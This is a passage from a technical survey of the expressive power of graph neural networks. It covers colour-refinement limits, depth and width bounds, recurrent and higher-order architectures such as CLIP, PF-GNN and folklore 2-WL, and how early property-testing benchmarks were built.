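Giving nodes some extra information about their surroundings does not remove these limits. One variant lets each node number its neighbours so that it can treat their messages differently. Garg and colleagues show that some numberings separate the two triangles from the six-node ring and others do not. For every quantity above, the variant fails with some numberings. DimeNet, a network for molecules that uses the distances and angles between atoms, separates the squares from the ring of eight, but it still cannot determine the girth, the diameter, the radius or the number of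 cycles in general, because other pairs of graphs have all the same local distances and angles.

### What colour refinement does determine

A network that cannot detect whether a pattern occurs cannot count it either. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) proposes counting as a measure of expressive power and reports that some widely used architectures fail at it. For colour refinement, Arvind and colleagues had already determined exactly which patterns must occur equally often in any two graphs with equal colour counts, and which must at least occur in both graphs or neither.

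The answer is mostly no. Patterns with a cycle all fail, by another application of the regular-graph lemma. Suppose that *F* has *k* nodes and a cycle of length *m*. For *k* ≥ 4, there is a graph *X* in which every node has degree *k* − 1 and every cycle is longer than *m*. Compare *k* copies of *X* with as many cliques of *k* nodes as *X* has nodes. Both graphs have the same size and degree, but the cliques contain *F* and the copies of *X* do not. (For triangles, *k* = 3, a ring of four nodes can serve as *X*.)

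Message-passing networks also cannot detect many patterns without cycles. The six-node ring contains a path of four nodes, but a triangle has too few nodes to contain one. The ring also contains three edges that share no nodes, while the two triangles contain at most two. Because a network cannot distinguish the ring from the two triangles, it cannot identify whether all the nodes of a graph can be paired up along edges.

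Apart from isolated nodes, colour refinement fixes the counts of only two kinds of pattern. The first is stars, in which one centre has *s* outer neighbours. For *s* ≥ 2, a graph contains

$$\sum_{v \in V} \binom{\deg v}{s}$$

of them, which depends only on the degrees. The other is a pair of edges without a common node. To count these, one takes all pairs of edges and subtracts the pairs that meet, which are the stars with *s* = 2. With six edges and six nodes of degree 2, this gives 15 − 6 = 9 for both the ring and the two triangles. For three more patterns, colour refinement fixes whether they occur but not how often: a path of three nodes together with one separate edge, with two separate edges, or with a second path of three nodes.

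Two graphs with equal colour counts have the same degree sequence, and therefore the same number of edges, since the degrees add up to twice that number. Arvind and colleagues also cite a result by Dell, Grohe and Rattan that two graphs have equal colour counts exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both. A homomorphism maps the nodes of the tree to nodes of the graph so that edges map to edges, but several tree nodes may map to the same graph node. For a path, the homomorphisms are the walks of that length. The six-node ring and the two triangles each have 6 · 2³ = 48 walks of three steps. Some of the walks in the ring visit four different nodes, but none of those in the triangles do. Colour refinement therefore determines the total number of walks, but not how many of them avoid repeating a node.

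It also determines whether a graph is a forest (a graph without cycles), as the result for the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel already implied. A message-passing network can check this by repeatedly deleting all nodes that have at most one remaining neighbour. This eventually deletes all of a forest, because every tree has a node with at most one neighbour. Nodes on a cycle always keep at least two neighbours, so they are never deleted. To carry out the deletions, each node stores a 1 while it remains, adds up its neighbours' numbers in every layer and switches to 0 when the sum is at most one.

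### Too few layers

A path of *n* nodes needs about *n*/2 rounds of deletion, so a network with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out the procedure on every graph. No other method works either. A three-layer network, for example, gives the same output on a path of ten nodes as on a path of seven nodes beside a triangle. After three rounds of colour refinement, the six nodes within two steps of an end differ in colour from the rest, but the other four nodes share one colour in both graphs. A fourth round separates these graphs, but a four-layer network still gives the same output on a similar pair with longer paths.

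Unique identifiers remove the colour-refinement limit but not the limit that comes from depth. Suppose a network has *L* layers and no readout. Each node outputs yes or no, and the graph counts as connected if every node outputs yes. Take two separate rings of 2*L* + 2 nodes each, and pick any node *v*. Its output depends only on the nodes within *L* steps and their identifiers. These nodes form a path, so at least one edge of the ring lies outside it. Remove that edge and any edge of the other ring, then join each loose end to one from the other ring. This gives a single ring, so a correct network must output yes at *v*. Nothing within *L* steps of *v* has changed, so its output on the two separate rings is also yes. The same argument applies to every node, so the network wrongly accepts the two rings as connected.

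With rings of 2*L* + 3 nodes, the same argument rules out bipartiteness, because two odd rings become one even ring. It also rules out planarity. If each edge of *K*<sub>3,3</sub> is replaced with a long path, the graph is still nonplanar, but what lies within *L* steps of any node also occurs in some tree, and trees are planar. Triangle-freeness, by contrast, can be identified in two layers if the vectors are large enough to hold lists of neighbours. In the first layer each node can collect its neighbours' identifiers, and in the second it can receive its neighbours' lists and compare them with its own.

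The condition that there is no readout matters because, as Loukas (2019) observes in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, one layer suffices if the readout is powerful enough. Each node collects its neighbours' identifiers, and the readout reconstructs the whole graph from these lists and computes the answer, so message passing contributes almost nothing.

### How depth trades against width

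Loukas's main results concern how much information the node vectors can hold. They relate to a network's depth *d* and its width *w*, the number of components in its largest node vector. Two assumptions make the networks more powerful: every node has a unique identifier, and each layer can compute any function of its input. But there is no readout, and each component holds only about log *n* bits, roughly enough to store one identifier.

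A message then carries about *w* log *n* bits. This makes the network equivalent to a standard model of distributed computing, in which computers at the nodes exchange short messages along the edges. Loukas could therefore translate known lower bounds on the number of rounds into bounds on depth and width. To detect a cycle of a given length *k*, a network needs

$$dw = \Omega\Big(\frac{n}{\log n}\Big)\ \text{ for odd } k \ge 5, \qquad dw = \Omega\Big(\frac{\sqrt n}{\log n}\Big)\ \text{ for even } k \ge 4.$$

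Here Ω means that the left side must grow at least in proportion to the expression on the right. A cycle of five nodes is hard to find because of the amount of information that must be sent, even though all its nodes lie within two steps of one another. A node with many neighbours cannot fit a list of them into one narrow message, so it needs either wider messages or more rounds. The bounds start at cycles of length four, so there is none for triangles.

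Computing the exact diameter requires *d* = Ω(*n*/(*w* log *n*) + δ<sub>*G*</sub>), where δ<sub>*G*</sub> is the diameter. Approximating the diameter to within a factor of 3/2 lowers the first term to √*n*/(*w* log *n*).

The bounds for connectivity and bipartiteness answer a slightly different question. Loukas assumes that the input graph is connected, so asking whether it is connected would be pointless. Instead, the input marks some of its nodes and edges, and the network must verify whether the marked part is connected or bipartite. This requires

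$$d = \Omega\Big(\sqrt{\frac{n}{w\log^2 n}} + \delta_G\Big).$$

All these bounds are worst-case, meaning that any smaller network fails on some graphs, but not necessarily on typical ones. They also apply to networks with anonymous nodes and no readout, since removing the identifiers can only make a task harder.

Loukas tested the relation in 2019 by training 240 networks with node identifiers to detect cycles of four nodes. On graphs of up to 16 nodes, even some small networks classified every test graph correctly. On larger graphs none exceeded 95% accuracy, and on the largest, with about 40 nodes, the best stayed below 80%. For a given graph size, almost every network above a certain value of *dw* succeeded, whether deep or wide. Loukas warns that the experiment cannot confirm how tight the bounds are, because a network may also fail through poor training. In a further run without identifiers,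 a network failed even on its training graphs, as the colour-refinement limit predicts. In another run, the identifiers changed from graph to graph and the network failed to generalise.

### Recurrent networks

One way to remove the fixed depth is to apply the same layer repeatedly, for a number of rounds that depends on the input. The graph neural network that Scarselli and colleagues introduced in 2008, before most of the theory, already worked this way, as Bonet (2026) notes in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*. Since 2024, theorists have worked out much of what such recurrent networks can express.

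Reachability is the simplest property that recurrence adds. Suppose some nodes are marked, and each node must determine whether it has a path to a marked one. A network with *L* layers fails when the nearest marked node is *L* + 1 steps away. Such failures led Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev (2024) to study recurrent networks in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic*. A recurrent network can store a 1 at marked nodes and a 0 elsewhere, then in each round replace every node's number with the maximum of its own and its neighbours' numbers. Once the numbers stop changing, the nodes with a 1 are exactly those that can reach a marked node.

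Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025), in *Repetition Makes Perfect*, proved that recurrent message-passing networks can distinguish nodes as well as colour refinement can. Their network repeatedly applies a single layer, which adds up the neighbours' vectors and feeds the result through a small ordinary neural network with finite-precision weights. Each node also receives the number of nodes in the graph as an input. Such a network can compute a function of the nodes if and only if an algorithm can compute the function and the function gives the same value to nodes that have the same colour in graphs of the same size. One network works for graphs of every size, and it needs only polynomially more time and memory than the algorithm.

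The "exactly when" also means that the colour-refinement limit still applies. Knowing the number of nodes does not help to separate the six-node ring from the two triangles, because both graphs have six. For functions of whole graphs, Rosenbluth and Grohe's theorem covers only connected graphs, so it does not apply to testing connectivity. They also show that random starting features let recurrent networks express every graph algorithm on connected graphs. This goes beyond colour refinement because of the randomness, not the recurrence.

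This result requires the size of the graph as an input. Without it, the nodes of a triangle and a six-node ring could never produce different outputs, because they receive identical messages in every round. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025) does not use the size and adds a component that determines when the network stops. These networks can express everything in the graded μ-calculus, a logic that can count neighbours and repeat a condition until nothing changes.

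Bonet studies networks that are given neither the graph's size nor a stopping signal and run until their vectors settle. They combine neighbours' vectors by taking a maximum or minimum, so they cannot count neighbours. Under conditions that can be partly checked from the weights, they express exactly the combinations of two kinds of statement: that some path leads to a node of a certain kind, and that no path does. They cannot nest one kind of statement inside the other, because nothing signals that the inner computation has finished.

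When a network is trained on small graphs and tested on larger ones, the important question is how the required number of steps grows. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) sorts tasks by whether this number stays bounded, grows more slowly than the diameter, or grows in proportion to it. With identifiers, triangle detection needs only a bounded number of steps. Checking whether a marked part of a ring is connected can require information from the far side, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the diameter.

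### The two obstacles side by side

The table treats the obstacles separately. In the middle column, networks can have any number of layers and a readout, but no identifiers. In the last column, they can have identifiers and vectors of any width, but no readout, and the number of layers must be the same for graphs of every size.

| Property | Anonymous nodes, any depth | Unique identifiers, fixed depth |
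|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | determined | impossible without a readout |
| Having no cycles | determined | impossible |
| Connectivity | not identified (six-node ring, two triangles) | impossible |
| Bipartiteness | not identified (*K*<sub>3,3</sub>, prism) | impossible |
| Planarity | not identified (prism, *K*<sub>3,3</sub>) | impossible |
| Value of the diameter | not identified (cube, ring of eight with opposite nodes joined) | impossible |
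| Triangle-freeness | not identified (*K*<sub>3,3</sub>, prism) | possible with two layers |
| Having no clique of four nodes | not identified (cube, two cliques) | possible with two layers |
| Having no cycle of a fixed length *k* ≥ 4 | not identified (ring of 2*k* nodes, two rings of *k*) | possible, but *dw* must grow with the graph |

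## Which more powerful networks can identify these properties?

Researchers have extended message passing in four main ways, most of them first published in 2019. A network can give each node information from a larger part of the graph, mark the nodes to tell them apart, keep a vector for every pair of nodes, or search through ways of marking a few nodes. Networks of all four kinds can identify connectivity, bipartiteness and triangle-freeness, but the computing resources they need differ greatly.

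A single marked node is enough for all three properties. Suppose node *v* starts with a special feature and all other nodes share an ordinary one. The mark affects the neighbours of *v* in the first layer, their neighbours in the second, and so on. With enough layers, each node's vector can record its distance from *v*. If the mark never reaches some nodes, the graph is disconnected. If an edge joins two nodes at the same distance from *v*, the graph contains an odd cycle, because the edge and the two shortest paths back to *v* form a closed walk with an odd number of steps. If that distance is 1, *v* lies on a triangle.

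The choice of *v* must not affect the answer, so the network has to run once for each node and combine the *n* results without regard to their order. This takes *n* times as long as ordinary message passing.

### Larger neighbourhoods

Collecting information from more distant nodes does not help by itself. From any node of the triangular prism, three nodes are one step away and two are two steps away, and the same is true of *K*<sub>3,3</sub>. A network that only collects the nodes within *k* steps therefore cannot separate the two graphs, even if it sorts the nodes by distance. The graphs differ in the edges between nodes at the same distance. *K*<sub>3,3</sub> has none, while in the prism two of a node's three neighbours share an edge, and so do the two nodes at distance 2.

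The *k*-hop network of Nikolentzos and colleagues makes use of these edges. It takes each node *v* in turn as a root and sorts the nodes within *k* steps into rings, where ring *R*<sub>*d*</sub> contains the nodes at distance exactly *d*. An edge can only run within a ring or between two consecutive rings. Every node *u* in the neighbourhood gets a temporary vector *x*<sub>*u*</sub>, and the network updates these vectors from the outermost ring inwards. At ring *d* it performs up to two updates:

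$$x_u \leftarrow \mathrm{UPDATE}_{d,\text{across}}\big(u,\ N(u)\cap R_{d+1}\big), \qquad x_u \leftarrow \mathrm{UPDATE}_{d,\text{within}}\big(u,\ N(u)\cap R_d\big),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \mathrm{UPDATE}(u,S) = \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}_1(x_u)+\sum_{w\in S}\mathrm{MLP}_2(x_w)\Big).$$

If *S* is empty, the network skips the update. At the end, the root combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, and the network discards the temporary vectors. Each ring has its own weights for the two updates, so a layer contains at most 2*k* update modules.

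Nikolentzos and colleagues proved that with suitable weights the network identifies

- triangle-freeness if *k* ≥ 1,
- bipartiteness if *k* ≥ (*l* − 1)/2, where *l* is the length of the shortest odd cycle,
- connectivity if *k* > δ<sub>min</sub>, where δ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest diameter of any connected piece.

For triangles, an update within the first ring happens only if two neighbours of the root share an edge. For bipartiteness, take a root on the shortest odd cycle. The two nodes on the far side of the cycle are (*l* − 1)/2 steps away and share an edge, so they trigger an update within their ring. No shortcut brings them closer, since it would create a shorter odd cycle. For connectivity, a root in the piece of smallest diameter has no nodes in any ring beyond δ<sub>min</sub>.

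The published proof for connectivity only compares a disconnected graph with connected graphs whose diameter exceeds δ<sub>min</sub>. A connected graph of smaller diameter also has empty outer rings, so the proof does not cover it. A second layer can distinguish such a graph from a disconnected one. After the first layer, each node's vector can include its degree. In the second layer, a node can subtract the number of neighbours in its own ring and the next ring from its degree, which leaves the number in the previous ring. It then divides a running count of nodes equally among those neighbours. If ring *k* is empty, the count that arrives at the root is the exact number of nodes in its piece. For a root in a small piece, this number is less than *n*. In a connected graph, either ring *k* contains nodes or the count is *n*.

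The conditions on *k* depend on the graph, and no fixed *k* is enough for every size. The *k*-disc kernel cannot distinguish the ring of 4*k* + 4 nodes from the two rings of 2*k* + 2 nodes, and neither can the *k*-hop network with any number of layers, because every root has the same neighbourhood. A larger *k* also needs much more computation. In a sparse graph of average degree *d̄*, the work per layer grows like *nd̄*<sup>*k*</sup>, up to a limit of *nm* for a graph with *m* edges. If every node has four neighbours, a three-step neighbourhood can contain 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 nodes.

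### Marks on every node

CLIP, the network of Dasoulas and colleagues, marks all the nodes at once. It first groups the nodes that have identical features. Within a group of *s* nodes, it assigns *s* different colours at random and appends each node's colour to its feature. (These colours are unrelated to those of colour refinement.) No two nodes now start with the same vector. The network runs *T* layers of message passing, adds up the node vectors, and repeats this for *k* different colourings. It then takes the maximum over the colourings in each component:

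$$h_G = \psi\Big(\max_{c \in C_k}\ \sum_{v \in V} h_v^{(T),c}\Big),$$

where *C*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set of colourings and ψ is a small ordinary neural network. Every colouring requires a full run over all *E* edges in all *T* layers, so the cost is *O*(*kET*).

If CLIP uses all possible colourings, one layer is enough to make it universal, meaning that it can approximate every continuous permutation-invariant function on graphs up to a fixed size. The main step of the proof shows that CLIP can separate any two graphs that are not isomorphic, such as the ring of six nodes and the two triangles. Colouring the ring 1 to 6 in order gives a pattern in which, for example, colour 1 has neighbours 2 and 6. A layer can output 1 at each node that matches this pattern and 0 at the others. The ring's best colouring then scores 6 in total. The best score for the two triangles is 2, because at most one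 node per triangle can match. If the node of colour 1 has neighbours 2 and 6, then node 2 has neighbours 1 and 6, but the pattern requires 1 and 3. The maximum over all colourings therefore separates the graphs.

The rest of the proof applies to many kinds of input. If a family of continuous functions separates all inputs, and one can combine the outputs of two members into one longer vector within the family, then adding an ordinary neural network on top makes the family universal. This follows from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions.

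The number of colourings is the product of the factorials of the group sizes. For 20 nodes without features it is 20!, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Dasoulas and colleagues doubt that any universal network could avoid such growth, because one that ran in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time test for isomorphism, and no such test was known in 2019.

In practice CLIP uses a small random sample of colourings, which makes the pattern-matching construction unreliable. Only 12 of the 720 colourings of a six-node ring match the pattern everywhere, so a random sample of 16 has about a 24% chance of including one of them. A second theorem shows that the expected output of a one-layer network with a single random colouring is also universal. Here the colours serve as identifiers. The network can learn to compute the right answer from any colouring, so the result hardly depends on which one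 it gets. The readout can then piece the graph together, as in Loukas's one-layer construction.

Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations*, take an average where CLIP takes a maximum. Let *f* be any function of a numbered graph, even one whose value changes with the numbering. Its average over all *n*! numberings π,

$$\bar f(G) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} f(\pi \cdot G),$$

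does not depend on how the nodes were originally numbered. The function *f* can therefore be a network that was never meant for graphs, such as one that reads the table of edges as an image or a sequence. If *f* is expressive enough, the average separates all graphs that are not isomorphic. One can also let *f* be a GIN that receives each node's number as an extra feature. Murphy and colleagues proved that the resulting network is strictly more powerful than colour refinement.

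Fewer numberings are needed when the nodes already have features. Formic acid, CH<sub>2</sub>O<sub>2</sub>, has five atoms and thus 120 numberings. But the atom types already distinguish the elements, so only the two hydrogens and the two oxygens need numbers, which leaves 1! · 2! · 2! = 4 numberings. For graphs without features, Murphy and colleagues suggest reusing a limited set of *m* numbers, which gives an ordinary message-passing network when *m* = 1.

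A simpler method is to give each node a random vector as its starting feature and to draw new vectors on every run. Dupty, Dong and Lee (2024) note in *PF-GNN* that random features make message-passing networks universal, but argue that the added noise interferes with learning. CLIP takes its colours from a fixed palette, so the same colours recur during training. However, the palette can be a problem on larger graphs if each colour has its own input component, because a network trained on graphs of 20 nodes has no trained weights for a twenty-first colour.

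### What is lost when invariance holds only on average

A network that samples a few colourings, numberings or random features is no longer permutation-invariant in a single run. Two runs on the same graph, or on two copies of it, can give different answers. The definition of identifying a property assumes that each graph has one fixed representation, so for a sampled network we can only measure how often it is right.

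How much this matters depends on how the network uses the node numbers. Suppose that *f* outputs 1 if nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and 0 otherwise. In the graph made of two triangles, 2 of the 20 sets of three nodes form a triangle, so *f* averages 0.1 over all numberings. For the six-node ring, it averages 0. These averages differ, but a single random numbering gives 0 for both graphs 90% of the time. Even with 16 numberings, the network misses the triangles in about 19% of runs. If *f* instead checks every set of three nodes and uses the numbers only to keep track of them, every run gives the right answer. The architecture doesn't ensure this second behaviour, so the network has to learn it.

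Training provides some pressure in that direction. Murphy and colleagues train with one random numbering per graph at each step. The output $\hat f$ for that numbering has the right average, but the error computed from it does not. For a target *y* and the squared error,

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \big(y-\bar f\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f).$$

Training therefore also penalises the variance between numberings, which pushes the network to ignore the numbering. In principle, training can make this variance arbitrarily small, according to Dasoulas and colleagues, but this may take very long. Averaging over more samples also reduces the variance, but it slows down every prediction.

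Another option is to number the nodes by a fixed rule, such as how central they are, instead of at random. Murphy and colleagues consider such rules useful only if the ordering is relevant to the task. The rules also need a way to break ties. If all the nodes in a graph look alike, any simple rule leaves them all tied, and breaking the ties by stored order makes the output depend on the original numbering again. A rule that produced the same numbered graph from every renumbered copy would amount to a test for isomorphism.

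### Vectors for pairs of nodes

Networks that keep a vector for each pair of nodes are fully invariant without sampling. One can think of the vector for (*u*, *v*) as the vector of *v* when *u* is marked, so these networks cover all *n* choices of the marked node at once.

The simplest such networks, invariant graph networks on pairs, alternate two kinds of operation. The first is a linear map that respects renumbering of the nodes. It can copy or transpose the array of pairs, or add up rows, columns, the diagonal or the whole array and distribute the totals. The second applies the same nonlinear function to every entry. These networks cannot identify any of the three properties. In a regular graph of degree *d*, suppose that an entry depends only on whether its two nodes are the same, neighbours or neither. Every row then contains one entry of the first type, *d* of the second and *n* −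 1 − *d* of the third, so all row sums are equal, and so are all column sums. The entries of the next layer therefore also depend only on the type of the pair, and the six-node ring and the two triangles get the same output. As with oblivious 2-WL, this happens because no operation matches the entry for (*u*, *w*) with the entry for (*w*, *v*).

Matrix multiplication does exactly this, because

$$(XY)_{uv} = \sum_{w\in V} X_{uw}\,Y_{wv}.$$

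Ring-GNN, which Dasoulas and colleagues compared with CLIP, combines matrix addition and multiplication. The provably powerful graph networks of Maron and colleagues, which apply small neural networks to every entry and then multiply the resulting arrays, have the power of folklore 2-WL. Multiplication gives them this power because it can count the colour combinations that folklore 2-WL uses. If *X* has 1s wherever a pair of nodes has colour *i*, and *Y* has 1s wherever a pair has colour *j*, and both have 0s elsewhere, then the entry of *XY* at (*u*, *v*) is the number of nodes *w* for which (*u*, *w*) has colour *i* and (*w*, *v*) has colour *j*. Folklore 2-WL records these numbers for all *i* and *j* in one round.

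Networks on pairs of nodes need much more memory and computation than message passing, even on small graphs. For a graph with 60 nodes of degree 4, message passing stores 60 vectors and sends 240 messages per layer. A network on pairs stores 3,600 vectors, and standard matrix multiplication takes 216,000 multiplications for each vector component.

### Why folklore 2-WL settles all three properties

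Folklore 2-WL identifies connectivity, bipartiteness and triangle-freeness because the colour of a pair determines how many walks of each length lead from one node to the other. Fürer (2017), in *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm*, states this fact without proof, but the argument is short. Let *A* be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The (*u*, *v*) entry of *A*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the number of walks of ℓ steps from *u* to *v*.

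The starting colours determine the walks of length 0 and 1, since they show whether *u* and *v* are the same node or neighbours. Now suppose that after *t* rounds the colours determine all walk counts up to length 2<sup>*t*</sup>. Any walk of up to twice that length splits at some node *w* into two parts of at most 2<sup>*t*</sup> steps, and

$$(A^{a+b})_{uv} = \sum_{w\in V} (A^a)_{uw}\,(A^b)_{wv}.$$

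The next round records the colours of (*u*, *w*) and (*w*, *v*) together for every *w*, so the new colour determines the sum. The maximum walk length that the colours cover doubles each round, so ten rounds cover all walks of up to 1,024 steps.

Each property can now be read from the colours:

- A graph is connected if and only if, for every pair (*u*, *v*), there is a walk of at most *n* − 1 steps from *u* to *v*.
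- A graph is triangle-free if and only if no walk of three steps returns to its start. Each triangle accounts for six such walks, one for each starting node and direction.
- A graph is bipartite if and only if no walk with an odd number of steps, up to *n*, returns to its start. An odd cycle is such a walk, and every odd closed walk contains an odd cycle.

Some colour must therefore occur a different number of times in two graphs of the same size if only one of them has the property. The two triangles and the six-node ring each have 48 three-step walks, but 12 return to their start in the triangles and none do in the ring. Colour refinement determines only how many walks leave each node, while folklore 2-WL also determines where they end.

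The same argument covers other quantities that message-passing networks cannot identify. The distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest walk between them, so the colours also determine the diameter and the radius. Arvind and colleagues proved that they determine the girth as well. Cycles are harder to count, because a walk may repeat nodes and a cycle may not. Fürer showed that folklore 2-WL determines the number of cycles of each length up to 6, and Arvind and colleagues extended this to length 7. Folklore 2-WL does not determine the number of cycles of length 8, since Fürer's program counted 11,952 of them in one graph and 11,688 in another with the same colour counts.

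### Searching over a few marks

The remaining approach comes from programs that test graphs for isomorphism exactly. When colour refinement stops, such a program picks a node, gives it a colour of its own and runs colour refinement again. It repeats this process, called individualisation and refinement, until all nodes have different colours. To keep the result independent of how the nodes are numbered, the program has to try every node that had the same colour as the one it picked, and these choices form a search tree.

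In the six-node ring, one mark leaves four groups: the marked node, its two neighbours, the next two nodes and the node opposite. A second mark on one of the neighbours gives all six nodes different colours, so the tree has 6 · 2 = 12 leaves. In the two triangles, the first mark has no effect on the other triangle, so the graphs already differ after one step. Separating all the nodes in the triangles takes four marks, and the tree has 6 · 2 · 3 · 2 = 72 leaves. The tree can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

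PF-GNN explores only part of this tree. It uses particle filtering, a method for tracking a changing state with a set of weighted samples. Each of the *K* samples, or particles, is a complete set of node vectors for the graph. One step of the method goes as follows:

1. A learned scoring function assigns each node a probability, and every particle draws a node to mark.
2. A small neural network changes the vector of the marked node, and a few layers of message passing spread the change.
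3. Another learned function rates the new node vectors, and the particle's weight is multiplied by this rating.
4. The method draws *K* new particles, mostly in proportion to the weights, so that promising branches of the tree get more of them.

After *T* steps, PF-GNN takes the weighted mean of the particles at each step and feeds these means to the readout. Ordinary training cannot adjust the random choice of nodes directly, so Dupty and colleagues add a term from reinforcement learning that makes choices that lead to a low error more likely.

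They proved that a representation built from the full tree separates all graphs that are not isomorphic. A second theorem gives the number of sampled paths needed to approximate the average over the tree. If two graphs' true averages differ by *d*, the sampled ones differ by *d* ± ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$K \ge \frac{8M^2\ln(4D/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where *D* is the number of components and every component lies between −*M* and *M*. With *M* = 1, *D* = 64, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this requires more than 6,800 paths. Dupty and colleagues used between 4 and 24 particles in their main experiments. Their proof also assumes that the paths are independent, which the resampling step violates. They argue that a few particles can be enough because many leaves of the tree are copies of one another. All 12 leaves for the six-node ring, for example, are the same up to rotation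 and reflection.

If the particles run in parallel, the running time on sparse graphs grows like *nT*. With eight particles and three steps, PF-GNN took about 3.5 times as long as the underlying network on one molecular dataset and about 4.5 times on another. Its output is still random, but PF-GNN chooses from far fewer possibilities than CLIP. Three marks on a graph of 20 nodes allow at most 20 · 19 · 18 = 6,840 outcomes, compared with 20! colourings for CLIP.

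### Beyond the three classic tests

With suitable weights and enough layers, any network as powerful as folklore 2-WL can classify every graph correctly in tests of connectivity, bipartiteness or triangle-freeness. These tests therefore cannot be used to rank networks above that level. A perfect score does not show that a network has reached that level, because marking one node at a time is enough to get one. The *k*-hop network is no more powerful than folklore 2-WL. Its temporary vectors belong to pairs of a root and another node, and folklore 2-WL can reproduce each of its updates.

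Comparing stronger networks requires graphs that folklore 2-WL cannot separate. Arvind and colleagues note that the smallest strongly regular examples are the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which each have 16 nodes. The nodes of the rook's graph are the squares of a 4×4 chessboard, and two squares are neighbours if they share a row or a column. The Shrikhande graph can use the same 16 squares, with opposite edges of the board joined so that a step off one side leads back in on the other. Each square's neighbours are the squares directly to its left and right, above and below it, and the two next to it along one of the diagonal directions.

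Every node in both graphs has six neighbours, and any two different nodes have exactly two neighbours in common, whether or not they are neighbours themselves. This is why folklore 2-WL makes no progress. For each type of pair (*u*, *v*), the counts of nodes *w* are the same in both graphs:

| Pair (*u*, *v*) | *w* is *u* or *v* | Neighbour of both | Neighbour of exactly one | Neighbour of neither |
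|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same node | 1 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Neighbours | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Different nodes, not neighbours | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

All pairs of the same type get the same new colour, so the procedure stops with the three colours it began with.

The two graphs match on all three classic properties. Both are connected, because any two nodes that are not neighbours have a common neighbour. Each contains 32 triangles, so neither is triangle-free or bipartite. Both are also non-planar, because each has 48 edges and a planar graph on 16 nodes has at most 42.

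The rook's graph contains cliques of four nodes, and the Shrikhande graph does not. Each row and each column of the rook's graph is such a clique, which makes eight in total. The six neighbours of a node and the edges among them are enough to show the difference. In the rook's graph, the other three squares in the node's row form a triangle, and so do the other three in its column. In the Shrikhande graph, the six neighbours form a ring. Message-passing networks cannot tell these two neighbourhoods apart. A four-clique consists of a node and a triangle among its neighbours, so the Shrikhande graph cannot contain one. Fürer built a 16-node pair by replacing each node of a four-clique with four new nodes, and he also found eight four-cliques in one graph and none in the other.

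No network limited to the power of folklore 2-WL can therefore identify whether a graph contains a four-clique. Marking two nodes is enough to separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. If a node *v* and one of its neighbours *u* are marked, colour refinement gives their two common neighbours a colour of their own. These two nodes are adjacent in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph, so the next round gives them different colours in the two graphs. PF-GNN can thus separate the graphs in two steps but not in one, however many particles it uses.

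## How were the first tests built, and what scores did they report?

Researchers built the first property tests for graph neural networks to show that a new architecture could do something message passing could not. Nikolentzos and colleagues did this in 2019, as did Dasoulas and colleagues, and Dupty and colleagues later added a smaller set of tests. In all three studies, ordinary message-passing networks scored little better than guessing, while the best version of each new network scored between about 80% and 100%. The three groups tested on quite different graphs, which affects how their scores should be interpreted.

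### Three recipes

To test CLIP, Dasoulas and colleagues started from Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each possible edge is present independently with probability *p*. For connectivity, they placed two connected ten-node graphs side by side to form a disconnected 20-node graph. They then added one random edge between the two parts to make a connected graph.

| | CLIP tests | *k*-hop tests | PF-GNN tests |
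|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs per property | 1,000 | 800 | 100 for training, 40 for testing |
| Nodes per graph | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Class balance | 500 and 500 | 400 and 400 | equal halves |
| Node features | same number on every node | same label on every node | same constant on every node |
| Random model | Erdős–Rényi | regular, degree 4 | random; regular for planarity |
| Connectivity | two connected pieces (*p* = 0.5), then one edge between them | both classes regular | two connected pieces, then one edge between them |
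| Bipartiteness | bipartite graph (*p* = 0.5), then one edge inside a group | both classes regular | bipartite graph plus one edge, either between the groups or inside one |
| Third property | triangle-free graph (*p* = 0.1), then random edges until a triangle appears | triangle-freeness, both classes regular | planarity: draw regular graphs and check each one |

In the CLIP tests, every graph has a near-twin with the opposite label. Dasoulas and colleagues do not say whether they kept twins together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they split it at random into ten parts, about nine in ten test graphs had their twin in the training set. A network that memorised its training graphs and copied the label of the closest match would then tend to give the wrong answer.

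Adding an edge also changes the number of edges, which any message-passing network can count. Dupty and colleagues avoided this problem in their bipartiteness test by adding one edge to every graph, between the two groups in the bipartite graphs and within one group in the others. In their connectivity test, still only one class has the extra edge.

Regular graphs avoid this problem, since a graph with 60 nodes of degree 4 always has 120 edges. But Nikolentzos and colleagues do not describe how they generated theirs. Almost every random four-regular graph of this size is connected and not bipartite. Drawing graphs at random and sorting them would take far too long to produce 400 disconnected or 400 bipartite ones, so the two classes must have come from different procedures.

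Other ways of generating the graphs can leave different clues to their labels. A large random four-regular graph has about (4 − 1)³/6 = 4.5 triangles on average, almost regardless of its size. If the disconnected graphs consisted of two independent random pieces, they would average about nine. A network that only counted triangles could then classify about 80% of the graphs correctly in the connectivity test. It would do even better on bipartiteness, because bipartite graphs have no triangles and about 99% of ordinary random four-regular graphs have at least one.

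### Circular skip links

The CLIP experiments included a fourth test, which Murphy and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2019. It has ten classes instead of two, and each class is a single graph. Each graph has *M* nodes arranged in a ring, with every node joined to the next one and to the nodes *R* steps away in either direction. The skip length *R* must have no common factor with *M*. Every node has four neighbours, two on the ring and two across the skips.

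Eleven is the smallest number of nodes for which two different graphs of this kind exist. In the drawing below, a # in row *i* and column *j* means nodes *i* and *j* share an edge.

```
        skip length 2                    skip length 3

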